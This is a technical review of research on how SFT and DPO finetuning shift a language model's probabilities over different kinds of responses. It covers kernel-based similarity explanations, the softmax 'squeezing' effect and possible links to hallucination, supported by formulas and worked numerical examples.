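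The DPO stage used 10,000 simple training examples. Ordinary DPO changed the model's output probabilities by a total variation distance of about 0.45, meaning close to half of the probability moved from some outputs to others. Afterward, the most likely token often received more than 80% of the probability. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy also grew, from 0.12 to 0.25.

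The paper's own method, Cooling-Weighted DPO, pushes down the probability of a rejected caption less strongly if that probability is already low. It reduced the distance to about 0.15 and kept the probability of the most likely token at 50–60%. Its captions scored 142.6 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people, compared with 137.2 for ordinary DPO.

These measurements show that DPO can change a large model's predictions considerably, but they do not show which kinds of text lose probability. Entropy could drop by the same amount whether that probability came from good alternative captions, irrelevant ones or gibberish. The study therefore tests related predictions on a much larger model, but does not replicate the curves for each kind of response.

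It does contain one indirect view of individual texts. For three images, Zhang and colleagues wrote wrong captions by hand and sorted them into easy, medium and hard ones. An easy wrong caption is one that the model can readily dismiss, so it is the nearest equivalent to an off-topic response. Over the course of training with their method, they recorded the weight that each caption would receive, given by

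weight = σ( (average log-probability per token − floor) / τ )

Here σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and τ controls how abruptly the weight changes around the floor. With the default floor of −3 and τ of 1, a caption with an average log-probability of −1 per token gets a weight of 0.88, one with −3 gets 0.5, and one with −6 gets 0.05. The weight falls only if the average log-probability falls, so a curve of weights also shows when the scores rise and fall, but distorts the size of the changes.

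The weights of the easy captions dropped quickly, those of the medium captions followed, and those of the hard captions stayed high for longer. The more obviously wrong a caption was, the sooner it lost probability. This is consistent with a model learning to separate plausible from implausible descriptions, but the evidence comes from three images and from a training method that treats improbable text differently from ordinary DPO. All the captions were also meaningful sentences, so the weights don't show whether the model would have treated a scrambled caption like an easy wrong one.

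## Training responses compared with unseen responses of the same kind

Most fluent texts become slightly more probable early in SFT, whether or not they answer the prompt. To isolate the effect of training on a particular text, Ren and Sutherland compare texts in the training data with unseen texts of the same kind.

### Two irrelevant answers to one prompt

In the cigarette example, the model trains on the irrelevant reply about games, paired with its own prompt, but never on the one about recipes. The scores of such training replies keep rising during SFT, while those of test-set replies rise briefly and then fall. If SFT taught the model only which replies suit which prompts, both kinds of reply should become less probable after the question about cigarettes. In an eight-epoch run on Anthropic-HH, the average for the training replies climbs from roughly −180 to above −130, overtaking the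 test-set replies, which start near −140 and peak at about −134. The initial gap of about 40 points predates training, so it must come from the texts themselves, perhaps from their length. The directions of the two curves are therefore better evidence than their levels.

Ren and Sutherland attribute the difference to several combined influences. Training on the correct answer about cigarettes slightly raises the scores of other normal English texts, including both irrelevant replies. But as the correct answer gains probability, other responses must lose some, which lowers both replies' scores. The reply about games gets a further increase because the model also trains on its exact words, after their own prompt, in every epoch. The model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so part of this increase carries over to the question about cigarettes. According to Ren and Sutherland, the combined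 upward pressure on the games reply always outweighs the decline.

The carry-over is less surprising when we look at single tokens. The word after "Let's take a look at the next month's release" depends much more on this phrase than on the prompt. If the model has learned to continue the phrase with "schedule" when the prompt is about games, it will probably also give that word a high probability when the prompt is about cigarettes. The prompt matters more for the first word of the reply, because no such phrase comes before it.

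### A probe set made from test prompts

Ren and Sutherland also compared the curves for the main probe set with those for the set built from test prompts, which contains no training text. The curves come from SFT of one Qwen and one Pythia model on Anthropic-HH.

The table lists four kinds of response, starting with the one whose curves differ most between the two sets. For the main set, the right column shows what the model trained on.

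| Response | Related training text in the main set |
|---|---|
| Chosen response | The same words after the same prompt |
| Training answer to another prompt | The same words after a different prompt |
| Chosen, rephrased to keep the meaning | A text with the same meaning after the same prompt |
| Chosen, rephrased to keep the format | A text with the same format after the same prompt |

Training on a response's exact words after the wrong prompt therefore affects its probability more than training on the same meaning after the right prompt. Results from the main set alone also suggest this, since good paraphrases of the correct answer eventually lose probability while irrelevant training answers continue to gain it. Much of SFT's effect seems tied to particular sequences of words.

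This order is rough because Ren and Sutherland judged it by looking at the curves and give no numbers for the differences. Neighboring rows could easily be closer than the table suggests. They made the comparison only for SFT. The two sets differ in both prompts and responses, so a larger gain in the main set could come partly from training on the prompts.

Neither set contains training answers scored after test prompts. That combination would be closest to ordinary use, where people ask a finetuned model new questions and the risk is that it responds with something from its training data.

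### The same texts during DPO

Once DPO begins, the training answers to other prompts lose their advantage, and their scores fall along with those of the test-set answers and the random sentences. The scores fall fastest when DPO follows ten epochs of SFT instead of one or none. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to a stronger squeezing effect.

DPO pushes up the score of every chosen response after its own prompt, which should also raise that response's score somewhat after other prompts. But chosen responses end up gaining little or nothing during DPO, so little can carry over. A rising score for irrelevant training answers could therefore explain errors that arise during SFT, but not errors that first appear during DPO.

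A model may still reuse training material after DPO, because a complete reply can become less probable while one phrase from it becomes the most likely continuation in some context.

### From higher scores to hallucinations

Ren and Sutherland infer from the SFT curves that a model may answer question A with all or part of the answer it was trained on for question B. In their abstract, they call this a "hypothetical explanation" of why finetuning strengthens certain hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as facts.

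Ren links the idea to a type of hallucination described by Ravichander and colleagues in 2025, in which a model repeats something from its pretraining data that was false or that made sense only in its original context. In Ren's example, a user asks for Python code to calculate an F1 score, a measure of how well a program classifies things. The model imports the function "fscore" from the scikit-learn library, which has no function of that name. The name may come from forum posts that used it informally. Ren expects such mistakes to be more common when two prompts concern similar topics, and suggests that more explicit prompts could help.

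Ren and Sutherland's experiment doesn't test these ideas. They paired prompts with irrelevant answers at random, so they did not vary how similar the prompts were. The forum posts would also be part of pretraining, whereas the curves show the effect of answers used in finetuning.

A higher score for a whole reply doesn't mean that the model is more likely to start writing it. Suppose an irrelevant reply has 20 tokens. Before SFT, the first has a probability of 0.0001 and the others 0.1 each, which gives a score of −53.0. After SFT, the first drops to 0.00005 and the others rise to 0.2 each, which gives a score of −40.5. The score rises even though the model is half as likely to begin the reply. Teacher forcing supplies the first token when the later ones are scored, but the model has to generate that token itself when it answers a user. Ren and Sutherland could check for this by plotting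 the first token separately from the rest.

Finetuning can also change the answers a model writes with little effect on test results based on its probabilities. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) finetuned three models on 9,600 short questions and answers about new facts from each of two fields. Accuracy fell by an average of 35 points on four tests that required written answers, but by only 0.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored by comparing the probabilities of the options. The models had started to answer almost everything briefly, as in the training answers. When asked to follow general instructions, they wrote a median of 20 words instead of 190.

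### Training material in generated answers

*MixSD* (2026) contains the most direct evidence that material from one answer can appear in another. The study finetuned models on facts about invented people, places and organizations, then classified their wrong answers on ordinary tests. After training on the larger set of facts, Qwen3-1.7B named an unrelated invented entity in 50.7% of its wrong MMLU answers. Another 48.0% were short stock answers in the style of the training data, and only 0.4% were ordinary reasoning mistakes. The 14,042 reported errors equal the number of questions in the MMLU test set, so the model apparently got every question wrong.

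After training on the smaller set, the same model gave a stock answer in 59.9% of its MMLU responses and named an invented entity in only 4.3%, once answering an arithmetic question with "Ormavel Valley". The form of the training answers thus carried over to MMLU much more often than their content. Larger models were less affected. Qwen3-8B answered 73.1% of the MMLU questions correctly before training on the smaller set and 67.4% after.

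This shows that the kind of error Ren and Sutherland propose does happen, but under harsh training conditions. The model trained for 20 epochs on short answers about at most 175 entities, with a learning rate at least twice Ren and Sutherland's. Many of the training tokens were also very unlikely under the model at the start. Depending on the model and dataset, 27–42% of the tokens in the factual answers had an initial probability below about 0.03%. When the model trained instead on versions of the answers written largely in its own words, invented entities appeared in at most 3.4% of the errors.

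In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) found a similar role for surprise in a more controlled experiment. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords, and added a single text to 20–40 consecutive training batches. One text associated joy with the color vermilion. A model trained on it completed a sentence about the color of polluted water by writing that the water is often a muddy brown but "can also be vermilion".

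For each text, Sun and colleagues divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before training, and averaged this ratio over several unrelated sentences on the same theme, such as colors. They confirmed that models with higher ratios also wrote the keyword more often. The keyword became more likely in the unrelated sentences when its initial probability in the training text was below about one in a thousand, but hardly more likely when it was higher. This held for the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models they tested.

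The effect was much weaker when the new sentence had a different theme, for example countries instead of colors. This supports Ren's expectation that similar prompts make the problem worse. It also suggests that the randomly paired prompts in the probe set are poorly suited to detecting the problem, although the scores rise even there.

A model can also reproduce training examples without their original prompts. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) prompted models with only the special markers that normally surround a conversation, and found that many of the resulting texts were identical or very close to examples from finetuning. But a model with no question to answer may fall back on familiar text, so this is weaker evidence about what it does with an unrelated question.

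There is also evidence that training a model on an answer does not always make it give that answer, even to the same question. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) finetuned Qwen3-4B-Base on worked solutions that ended in wrong answers. The model's accuracy on the same problems rose from about 13% to 34.6%, nearly as high as the 36.4% after training on correct solutions. Accuracy should have collapsed if the model had memorized the wrong solutions, so it seems to have learned how to work through a problem without adopting the wrong results.

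### Finetuning on new facts

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues reported that models finetuned on facts that were new to them began to give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. Ren and Sutherland present their account as a possible explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the finding by training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model's accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed at about 96% when the training data contained only known facts, so finetuning alone did not cause the drop.

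To find out why learning new facts damages a model's existing knowledge, Kaplan and colleagues made up places and assigned them to real countries. Some names resembled those of real places, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After the model learned 10,000 such facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points with the realistic names and by 2.1 points with the codes. With a million facts, it fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes.

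The result fits better with the idea that learning one answer changes the model's answers to similar questions. If the model had only learned to guess, both kinds of names should have done similar damage. In the paper's example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to place Milan there too. This resembles Ren and Sutherland's account, except that the effect depends heavily on how similar the questions are.

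Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy, which treats all wrong answers alike, so their results do not show how often the model's wrong answers came from its training data. Counting the wrong answers that also occurred in training would not help much in this experiment, because it used thousands of invented places, and nearly every country would be a training answer for some of them.

Other hallucinations may have a different cause. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed from the training answers claims that the base model could not consistently recall by itself. The finetuned models then made fewer false statements on two factuality tests and were better at declining questions they could not answer. Ordinary SFT may therefore encourage models to state things they do not know, without copying them from any particular training answer. But removing unfamiliar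 claims also removes improbable words, which spread most in Sun and colleagues' experiment, so both explanations remain possible.

To test directly whether the rising scores correspond to actual hallucinations, researchers could have the original study's models answer new prompts before and after SFT, and count distinctive phrases that also occur in training answers to other prompts. They could use phrases from test-set answers as a control, because finetuning on a dataset makes its general style more common even when the model copies nothing. The scores would correspond to hallucinations if only the phrases from training answers became more frequent, and mainly in false statements.

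## The view that scores follow similarity to the training text

Ren and Sutherland explain their curves mainly by how strongly an update on one text affects the scores of others. They argue that training on an answer raises the scores of texts that the network processes in a similar way, while very different texts only lose probability. They base this explanation on a formula for the effect of a single update.

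### The effect of one update

Suppose a network trains on an input x_u with the correct output y_u, and we want to know how this changes its predictions for another input x_o. For now, each input has a single output, such as the next token after some context.

Let G be the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each logit. Let J(x) be the table of derivatives of each logit with respect to each parameter, for input x. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is J(x_u)ᵀG, so gradient descent with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η J(x_u)ᵀG. This changes the logits for x_o by about J(x_o) times as much, which is −η J(x_o) J(x_u)ᵀ G. If we write K for the product J(x_o) J(x_u)ᵀ, and A for the step that converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability, we get

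Δ log π(· | x_o) ≈ −η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u, y_u)

The approximation leaves out terms proportional to η², which are small when the learning rate is small.

G is the error signal. In SFT, it equals the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the correct token's probability. Because of the minus sign in the formula, the update pushes the correct token's logit up and all the others down, as described earlier.

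K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how far the two inputs depend on the same parameters in the same way. Each entry is the dot product of two gradients, one for a logit at x_o and one for a logit at x_u. A step that raises one logit also raises the other if the gradients point in the same direction, and has no effect on the other if they are at right angles. With a vocabulary of V tokens, K has V × V entries. Ren and Sutherland usually summarize K by its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

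A depends only on the current prediction for x_o. It subtracts the probability-weighted average change across all logits from each logit's change. In the vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, suppose the second token is correct, x_o and x_u are the same input, and ηK is 0.2 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere. The logits then change by −0.134, +0.152 and −0.018. Their weighted average is −0.055, and subtracting it gives log-probability changes of −0.079, +0.207 and +0.037. The third token becomes more probable even though its logit fell, because the first token's logit fell further.

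### Fours and nines

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with LeNet, a small network for recognizing images, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One update on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" for other images of a 4. It also raises the probability of "4" for an image of a 9, because the two digits look alike and K is large. The predictions for an image of a 0 hardly change.

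These effects add up over many updates. Training on nines also makes the label "9" more probable for images of a 4, so partway through training the network confuses these two digits more than most other pairs. The same happens with 5 and 3, and with 8 and 5. Ren notes that the pattern gradually disappears toward the end of training.

The digit example shows why training can make a text more probable even when that text is not in the training data. A fluent sentence that does not answer the prompt would be like the image of a 9, because it is wrong but similar enough to the training text for training to raise its probability.

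### From single predictions to whole responses

A response has many tokens, and the prediction for each one depends on the tokens before it. Teacher forcing makes the extension simple, because the whole context at each position is known in advance. The input is now the prompt together with the preceding tokens of the response. For each position in the observed response, the formula adds up the effects of all positions in the training response:

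change at position m ≈ −η Σₗ Aₘ Kₘ,ₗ Gₗ

Two 13-token responses have 169 pairs of positions, each with its own matrix K. If the responses share a prompt, their contexts at the first position are identical because each contains only the prompt. From the second position on, the contexts can differ, so K depends on the responses as well as the prompt.

In SFT, the error signal at each position is the predicted distribution minus the correct token. DPO has two error signals:

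G⁺ = β(1 − a)(π − y⁺)  and  G⁻ = β(1 − a)(π − y⁻)

Here π is the predicted distribution at a given position in the relevant response, y⁺ and y⁻ mark the correct token there, and a is σ of the preference margin. The update follows K⁺G⁺ − K⁻G⁻, where K⁺ and K⁻ relate the observed text to the chosen and the rejected response. DPO therefore works like SFT on the chosen response combined with reversed SFT on the rejected one, both scaled by β(1 − a).

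This factor reduces the effect of pairs that the model already separates well. With a β of 0.1, the factor is 0.05 at the start of training, when the margin is zero. It falls to about 0.005 at a margin of 3 and rises to about 0.095 at a margin of −3. A larger β makes the model update less only when the margin is above about 1.3, not at every positive margin as Ren and Sutherland write. At smaller positive margins, the larger β in front of the bracket outweighs the smaller value of 1 − a.

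At 0.05, the DPO error signals start at a twentieth of the size they would have in SFT. The updates aren't necessarily that much smaller, because the formula assumes plain gradient descent, while optimizers such as Adam rescale each update according to the size of recent gradients, which can undo much of the reduction.

### How the view explains the SFT curves

Ren and Sutherland attribute each curve to two effects. Training on an answer raises the scores of similar texts, and raises them more when K is larger. Because probabilities must sum to one, it also lowers the scores of all other responses.

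The training answer gets the full upward push, so its score keeps rising. Paraphrases, rejected responses and unrelated sentences are all ordinary English, so they get a weaker upward push, which at first outweighs the downward pressure. As the model learns the training answer, the error signal shrinks. When the correct token has a probability of 0.9, for example, its upward push is only 0.1. The push on similar texts weakens too, and their scores begin to fall. Scrambled texts share so little with the training answer that they get almost no upward push, and their scores fall from the start. The same reasoning also applies to the steady rise in the scores of training answers to other prompts.

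This account is attractive because it derives four differently shaped curves from one mechanism. It also applies to any network trained by gradient descent and does not require the model to have learned anything about relevance or grammar as such.

However, a shrinking error signal alone does not explain why the curves rise and then fall, because if G only became smaller, they would flatten instead of reversing. The entries of G add up to zero, so the upward push on the correct token always equals the total downward push on the others. When the correct token reaches a probability of 0.9, for example, both are 0.1.

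An experiment in Ren's thesis shows how a reversal can happen. Ren trained a small network on artificial data with three classes and tracked its predictions for individual training examples. The prediction for a mislabeled example first moved towards the class of its neighbors, then towards the wrong label it had been given. It changed direction because the network soon classified the neighbors correctly, so their error signals faded while the mislabeled example's own error signal remained large.

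Something similar could happen in SFT. Early updates may mainly teach the model what all the training answers have in common, such as an assistant's manner, which would also raise the scores of other fluent replies. Later updates would then mainly teach the particular words of each answer, which helps few other texts. This would preserve the similarity view, but it requires both the kind and the size of the error to change during training.

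### Evidence from closely related texts

If similarity to the training text determines the strength of the upward pull, the scores of more similar texts should rise for longer. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why the scores of test-set responses start to fall later than those of ChatGPT's random sentences. The test-set responses share the conversational manner of the training data, and the downward pressure should be about the same for both, so they attribute the delay to a stronger upward pull.

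The order fits the idea that a conversational manner carries over early in training. But the two kinds of text differ in other ways, including author, subject and, on UltraFeedback, length. Ren and Sutherland also inferred the larger K from the later turning point rather than measuring it.

The run in which they trained on the rejected responses instead gives stronger evidence, because they changed the training text and kept the probe texts the same. In that run, scores fell more slowly for rephrasings of the rejected responses than for rephrasings of the chosen ones. This reversal shows that the chosen rephrasings were not simply easier to predict.

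Rephrasings that keep the format usually score higher than those that keep the meaning. Ren and Sutherland take this as a sign that the model may be more sensitive to format than to meaning during SFT. The reason may be simpler. When they asked ChatGPT for rephrasings that keep the meaning, they told it to use as many different words as possible, which favors unusual wording. In the cigarette example, "I can try to give you more help" became "I will endeavor to provide further assistance". A model would give such a sentence a lower score even before any finetuning.

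The comparison with test prompts suggests that meaning matters more than format, because training on the original answer changed the curves of rephrasings that kept its meaning more than the curves of those that kept its format. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that format matters more.

Ren and Sutherland ran SFT separately on the chosen responses, the rejected responses, ChatGPT's meaning-preserving rephrasings of each, and shuffled chosen responses. More surprisingly, training on a ChatGPT rephrasing affected other ChatGPT texts more than it affected the original response, regardless of how much the ChatGPT texts differed in meaning. Ren and Sutherland suggest that ChatGPT has favorite idioms and phrases that act as a fingerprint.

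The result supports the idea that the network has its own measure of similarity, in which a shared author can count for more than shared meaning. It also makes the theory harder to test, because if we cannot tell by reading two texts how similar they are by that measure, we need to measure K before we can predict how training on one will affect the other.

### Does the pattern of influence stay the same?

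The formula describes a single update, so to explain curves that cover thousands of updates, Ren and Sutherland assume that training on one text has roughly stable relative effects on other texts throughout the run. The size of K may change, as long as the texts that benefit most from training on a given answer early in the run are still among those that benefit most later.

Ren and Sutherland tested this directly on MNIST. They selected 20 images of each digit, computed K for all pairs of the 200 images after each epoch, and averaged its size for each pair of digits. The ranking of the digits by size changed a lot in the first 30 or so of the 1,000 epochs. After that it remained fairly stable, though the sizes continued to change. They consider the last 200 epochs the closest equivalent to finetuning, and K changed much less then than at the beginning.

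They did not compute K for the language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single matrix has 2.5 billion entries, and every pair of token positions needs its own matrix. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses the same formula and calls the direct calculation infeasible for a model with 7 billion parameters. It also limits its analysis to the first token of the response.

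Ren and Sutherland instead calculated a lower bound from the changes in the scores. The size of a product of matrices cannot exceed the product of their sizes, so the formula implies

(size of Δ log π)² / ( (size of A)² × (size of G)² ) ≤ η² × (size of K)²

They tracked the left-hand side for 12 kinds of response during SFT and DPO and found it relatively stable. (The printed version defines G as the observed text's error signal, but the derivation requires the training text's error signal.) They also tracked the average change in log-probability, because the bound contains only squares and so doesn't show whether the log-probability rose or fell.

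This test is partly circular, because the bound is large when the log-probabilities change a lot, and K is supposed to explain those changes. The bound's stability shows that the different kinds of text kept responding to training in a fairly regular way, but not that similar gradients were the reason. A small bound does not show that K is small, because a large K can have little effect if it acts in a direction that A mostly cancels. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) nevertheless treats the assumption as validated and extends it: it assumes that the relative influence of two examples after pretraining resembles their influence during it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also needs an assumption about the kernel for its proofs about how texts interact.

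*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) provides better evidence for stability. It compared a language model's kernel during finetuning with the kernel at the start. The kernel's size changed, but its direction stayed nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that two matrices are proportional. This is close to what Ren and Sutherland assume. However, the largest entries dominate the cosine, so it could stay near 1 even if the small entries changed considerably. If K is very small for scrambled text, as Ren and Sutherland expect, a change in K for that text would hardly affect the cosine.

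Two theoretical results also give reason to expect the kernel to stay stable. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that a pretrained transformer's kernel remains stable if the network is wide enough. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that finetuning with regularization stays close to a linear approximation around the pretrained model, in which case a fixed kernel describes it well. Neither result guarantees stability for a small model trained for ten epochs of SFT and then eight of DPO. Ren acknowledges that the analysis becomes less certain if finetuning substantially changes the model's internal representations.

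Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, report that the parameters of LLaMA 3 8B drifted by less than 0.011 on average during finetuning. This makes a stable kernel plausible but doesn't measure its stability directly. They also examined kernels at single token positions in three models, including LLaMA 3 8B. The sum of each kernel's eigenvalues was between 1.5 and 5.2 times the largest one, so a single direction accounted for between about a fifth and two thirds of the total. When gradients share a few directions to this extent, training on one text should affect many others. This fits the broad early rise in the scores of fluent texts, but it also suggests that training might affect any text made of ordinary words, even a scrambled one.

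### Why scrambled text falls

In the formula, K multiplies the whole error signal, including the downward pushes. If K were close to zero, the scores would hardly change in either direction, just as training on a 4 hardly changes the predictions for a 0. This conflicts with Ren and Sutherland's explanation for scrambled text, which is that K is very small, so the upward pull is negligible and the downward pressure outweighs it. The conflict remains however we measure K.

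The first token is an exception because its context is the same for every response to a prompt, but in the example about France it lowered the scrambled answer's score by only 1.1 points.

Only one of the 1,250 updates in an epoch includes the answer to any given prompt. The other 1,249 train on responses to other prompts. Each prompt has its own probability distribution over responses, so those updates can lower the score of a scrambled text only through K.

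The probe set made from test prompts supports this. The model never trains on answers to those prompts, so no training answer can draw probability away from other responses. Yet Ren and Sutherland name only four kinds of response whose curves clearly differed between the two probe sets, and scrambled texts are not among them. The scores of scrambled texts apparently fell much the same way whether or not the model had trained on the prompt.

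Ren and Sutherland's own lower bound on K also suggests that K is large for scrambled texts. The bound was high when they trained on any kind of natural-language response, especially towards the end of finetuning. They note that the training's influence on scrambled texts was negative and attribute it to the downward pressure, but their argument from dissimilarity does not predict an influence that acts through a large K.

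The formula can accommodate this if we consider K's direction as well as its size. K can turn an upward push on one token into a downward push on another. Suppose the model learns to expect grammatical continuations more strongly in many contexts. The next token in a scrambled text is rarely a grammatical continuation, so its probability would fall. Training would then affect scrambled text strongly because the network processes it partly like normal text. Ren lists ignoring K's direction as a limitation of the analysis.

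### What would make the explanation independent

As it stands, the theory has some freedom to fit whatever happens. One can explain a score that rises for a long time by saying that K is large, and one that soon falls by saying that K is small. The predictions that Ren and Sutherland based on the design of the texts are more convincing, particularly that the scores of rephrasings should follow the score of the response they came from. They explained the ChatGPT texts and the turning points after seeing the results.

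Researchers can compute kernels for language models in simpler settings. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) studied tasks such as topic classification, where a model chooses among a few labels, and published precomputed kernels with its code.

For the probe set, it isn't necessary to compute the full matrix. The expected change in one response's score is simply

Δ log π(y_o | x_o) ≈ −η × (gradient of log π(y_o | x_o)) · (gradient of the loss on y_u)

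This takes one gradient for each of the two texts, the same calculation that training performs at every step. TracIn, a measure that Ren and Sutherland cite, estimates the influence of training examples in this way. One could calculate these products before finetuning, use them to predict which scores will rise or fall, and compare the predictions with the curves. Splitting the error signal into its upward and downward parts could show which part lowers the scores of scrambled texts. This experiment would be manageable on a model with 410 million parameters.

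### The fall during DPO

Similarity explains the order of the curves in DPO fairly well, because training directly pushes the scores of chosen responses up and those of rejected responses down, and it pushes the scores of their rephrasings in the same directions but more weakly.

Similarity does not explain why nearly all scores fall, or why they fall so fast. The upward and downward error signals have the same factor β(1 − a), so their effects should largely cancel for a text that is about equally similar to both responses. The purple cat text is no more similar to the rejected answer about cigarettes than to the chosen one, and shuffled unrelated text should be affected even less. Yet the scores of both fell much faster during DPO than during SFT.

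The averages that Ren and Sutherland tracked alongside their bound show the same imbalance. During DPO, the accumulated change was positive only for the chosen response, at about 0.5, compared with up to about 8 during SFT. It was clearly negative for almost everything else. The factor β(1 − a) should also weaken the updates as the model separates more pairs, but the scores kept falling for several epochs.

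Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pressures cannot explain why almost every score falls so quickly. The push on the rejected response also lowers the scores of similar texts, but this effect should weaken as similarity decreases, and they think it unlikely to be strong enough. They therefore add the squeezing effect, which depends on how probable the rejected response already is.

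## The view that scrambled text falls because of how softmax redistributes probability

Ren and Sutherland attribute the broad fall in scores during DPO to a squeezing effect, which they trace to softmax. The DPO loss doesn't determine which responses outside the data gain or lose probability. But they argue that when gradient-based training pushes down an already unlikely output, it strongly tends to move probability to the most likely output and lower most of the others too. On this view, scrambled text loses probability because its tokens are unlikely, whether or not the model has learned anything about word order.

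### What happens when training penalizes one output

Ren and Sutherland prove their result for multiclass logistic regression, a model with a single trainable layer that computes logits from a fixed numerical description of the input. It makes one prediction, like a language model predicting one token. To penalize an output y, training takes a step that raises the loss for y instead of lowering it. The new logits are

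z + η(p − e_y)

Here z stands for the old logits and p for the old probabilities. The term e_y is 1 for the penalized output and 0 for all others, and η combines the learning rate with the size of the input description. The logit of the penalized output falls by η(1 − p_y), and the logit of every other output rises by η times that output's probability.

For any starting distribution and any step size, the penalized output becomes less probable, because its logit is the only one that falls. The most likely of the other outputs also always becomes more probable, because its logit rises at least as much as any other.

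Ren and Sutherland have no such guarantee for the remaining outputs and describe only trends. Probable outputs tend to gain probability and improbable ones tend to lose it. More outputs lose probability when the distribution is already concentrated on a few, and the losses are larger when the penalized output was unlikely.

Ren explains why the most likely output benefits. A training step can make an output less probable by lowering that output's logit or by increasing the sum in softmax's denominator. The exponential function is steepest at high values, so raising the highest logit increases the sum more than raising any other logit by the same amount. All outputs share this sum, so when it grows, an output loses probability unless its own logit rises enough to compensate.

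### A worked example

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, and η is 1. Penalizing the last token lowers its logit by 0.99 and raises the other three by 0.90, 0.07 and 0.02. The table shows the resulting probabilities for this case and two others.

| Before | Penalized token | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.02, 0.01 | Last | 0.957, 0.032, 0.009, 0.002 |
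| 0.90, 0.07, 0.02, 0.01 | First | 0.885, 0.082, 0.022, 0.011 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Last | 0.297, 0.297, 0.297, 0.109 |

When training penalizes the unlikely last token, the second and third tokens lose more than half of their probability, even though their logits rise. Penalizing the most likely token instead raises the probability of all the others. In the flat distribution, the other three tokens gain probability equally.

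On the probe's logarithmic scale, the most likely token in the first case gains only 0.06 points, while the third token loses 0.82. If each token in a 13-token scrambled text lost this much, the text's score would drop by more than ten points. Squeezing can therefore greatly lower the scores of improbable texts while moving little probability.

For small steps, we can work out exactly which tokens gain. A token i that training does not penalize gains probability if

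pᵢ > (sum of all squared probabilities) − p_y

In the first case, the right-hand side is 0.815 − 0.01 = 0.805, so only a token with a probability above 0.805 gains. If training penalizes the first token instead, the right-hand side is 0.815 − 0.90, which is negative, so all other tokens gain. They also all gain in the flat distribution, where the right-hand side is zero. The directions of change in the example therefore don't depend on the large step. A more concentrated distribution has a larger sum of squares, and an unlikely penalized token subtracts almost nothing from it.

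Ren and Sutherland simulated the same cases with 50 outputs. When all outputs had a probability of about 0.02, penalizing one spread its lost probability evenly over the others. They then concentrated the distribution on outputs 5 to 11. Penalizing output 11, the likeliest, moved probability to outputs 6, 9 and 10 and left the rest almost unchanged. Penalizing output 42, which had a probability of about 10⁻⁵, raised output 11 and sharply lowered all the others, including 6, 9 and 10. The effect was stronger with 1,000 outputs, although they note that the effective learning rate may have been higher too. Ren and Sutherland expect the effect to matter even at low learning rates, because language models have vocabularies of 50,000 tokens or more.

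### Why the penalty does not fade

The downward push on a token's logit is η(1 − p_y), so it gets slightly stronger as the token becomes less likely. This is because the loss contains the logarithm of the probability, which can fall without limit. Halving a probability lowers its logarithm by 0.69, whether the probability is 0.5 or 0.000001. In SFT, by contrast, the push on a wrong token shrinks as its probability falls.

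A penalty on the probability itself would fade in the same way, because it multiplies every logit change by p_y. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to describe squeezing in reinforcement learning. In its formula, the rise in another token's logit is proportional to the product of the two tokens' probabilities. Under this form, penalizing the last token in the worked example would raise the most likely token's logit by only 0.009 instead of 0.90.

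This difference helps explain why off-policy data matter. On-policy training penalizes a response only when the model produces it, so unlikely responses are rarely penalized, and the average push on a response is scaled by its probability. A fixed dataset presents the same rejected response in every epoch, however unlikely it has become. DPO weakens its updates as the preference margin grows, but that margin reflects how well the model separates the pair, not how improbable the rejected response is.

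Concentration of probability may still limit reinforcement learning on a model's own answers. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that further training on mathematics questions did not steadily improve a model's chance of solving a competition problem at least once in 128 attempts. They attribute this to squeezing.

### The upward push on the chosen response

The proof covers a penalty on its own, but DPO also pushes up the chosen response. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same context, the upward and downward pushes have equal strength and the terms containing p cancel, so the chosen token's logit rises, the rejected token's logit falls, and the other logits don't change.

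In the worked example, rewarding the second token while penalizing the last gives probabilities of 0.808, 0.171, 0.018 and 0.003. The most likely token now loses probability, so there is no squeezing. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation, which Razin and colleagues had also pointed out.

The cancellation lasts only as long as the contexts are identical. Suppose the chosen response begins "I think" and the rejected one begins "I don't believe". The first and second words have the same context in both responses, but the contexts differ from the third word on, so the rejected response's penalty no longer has a matching upward push in the same context. Ren argues that squeezing can therefore build up over the rest of a response and over many training pairs.

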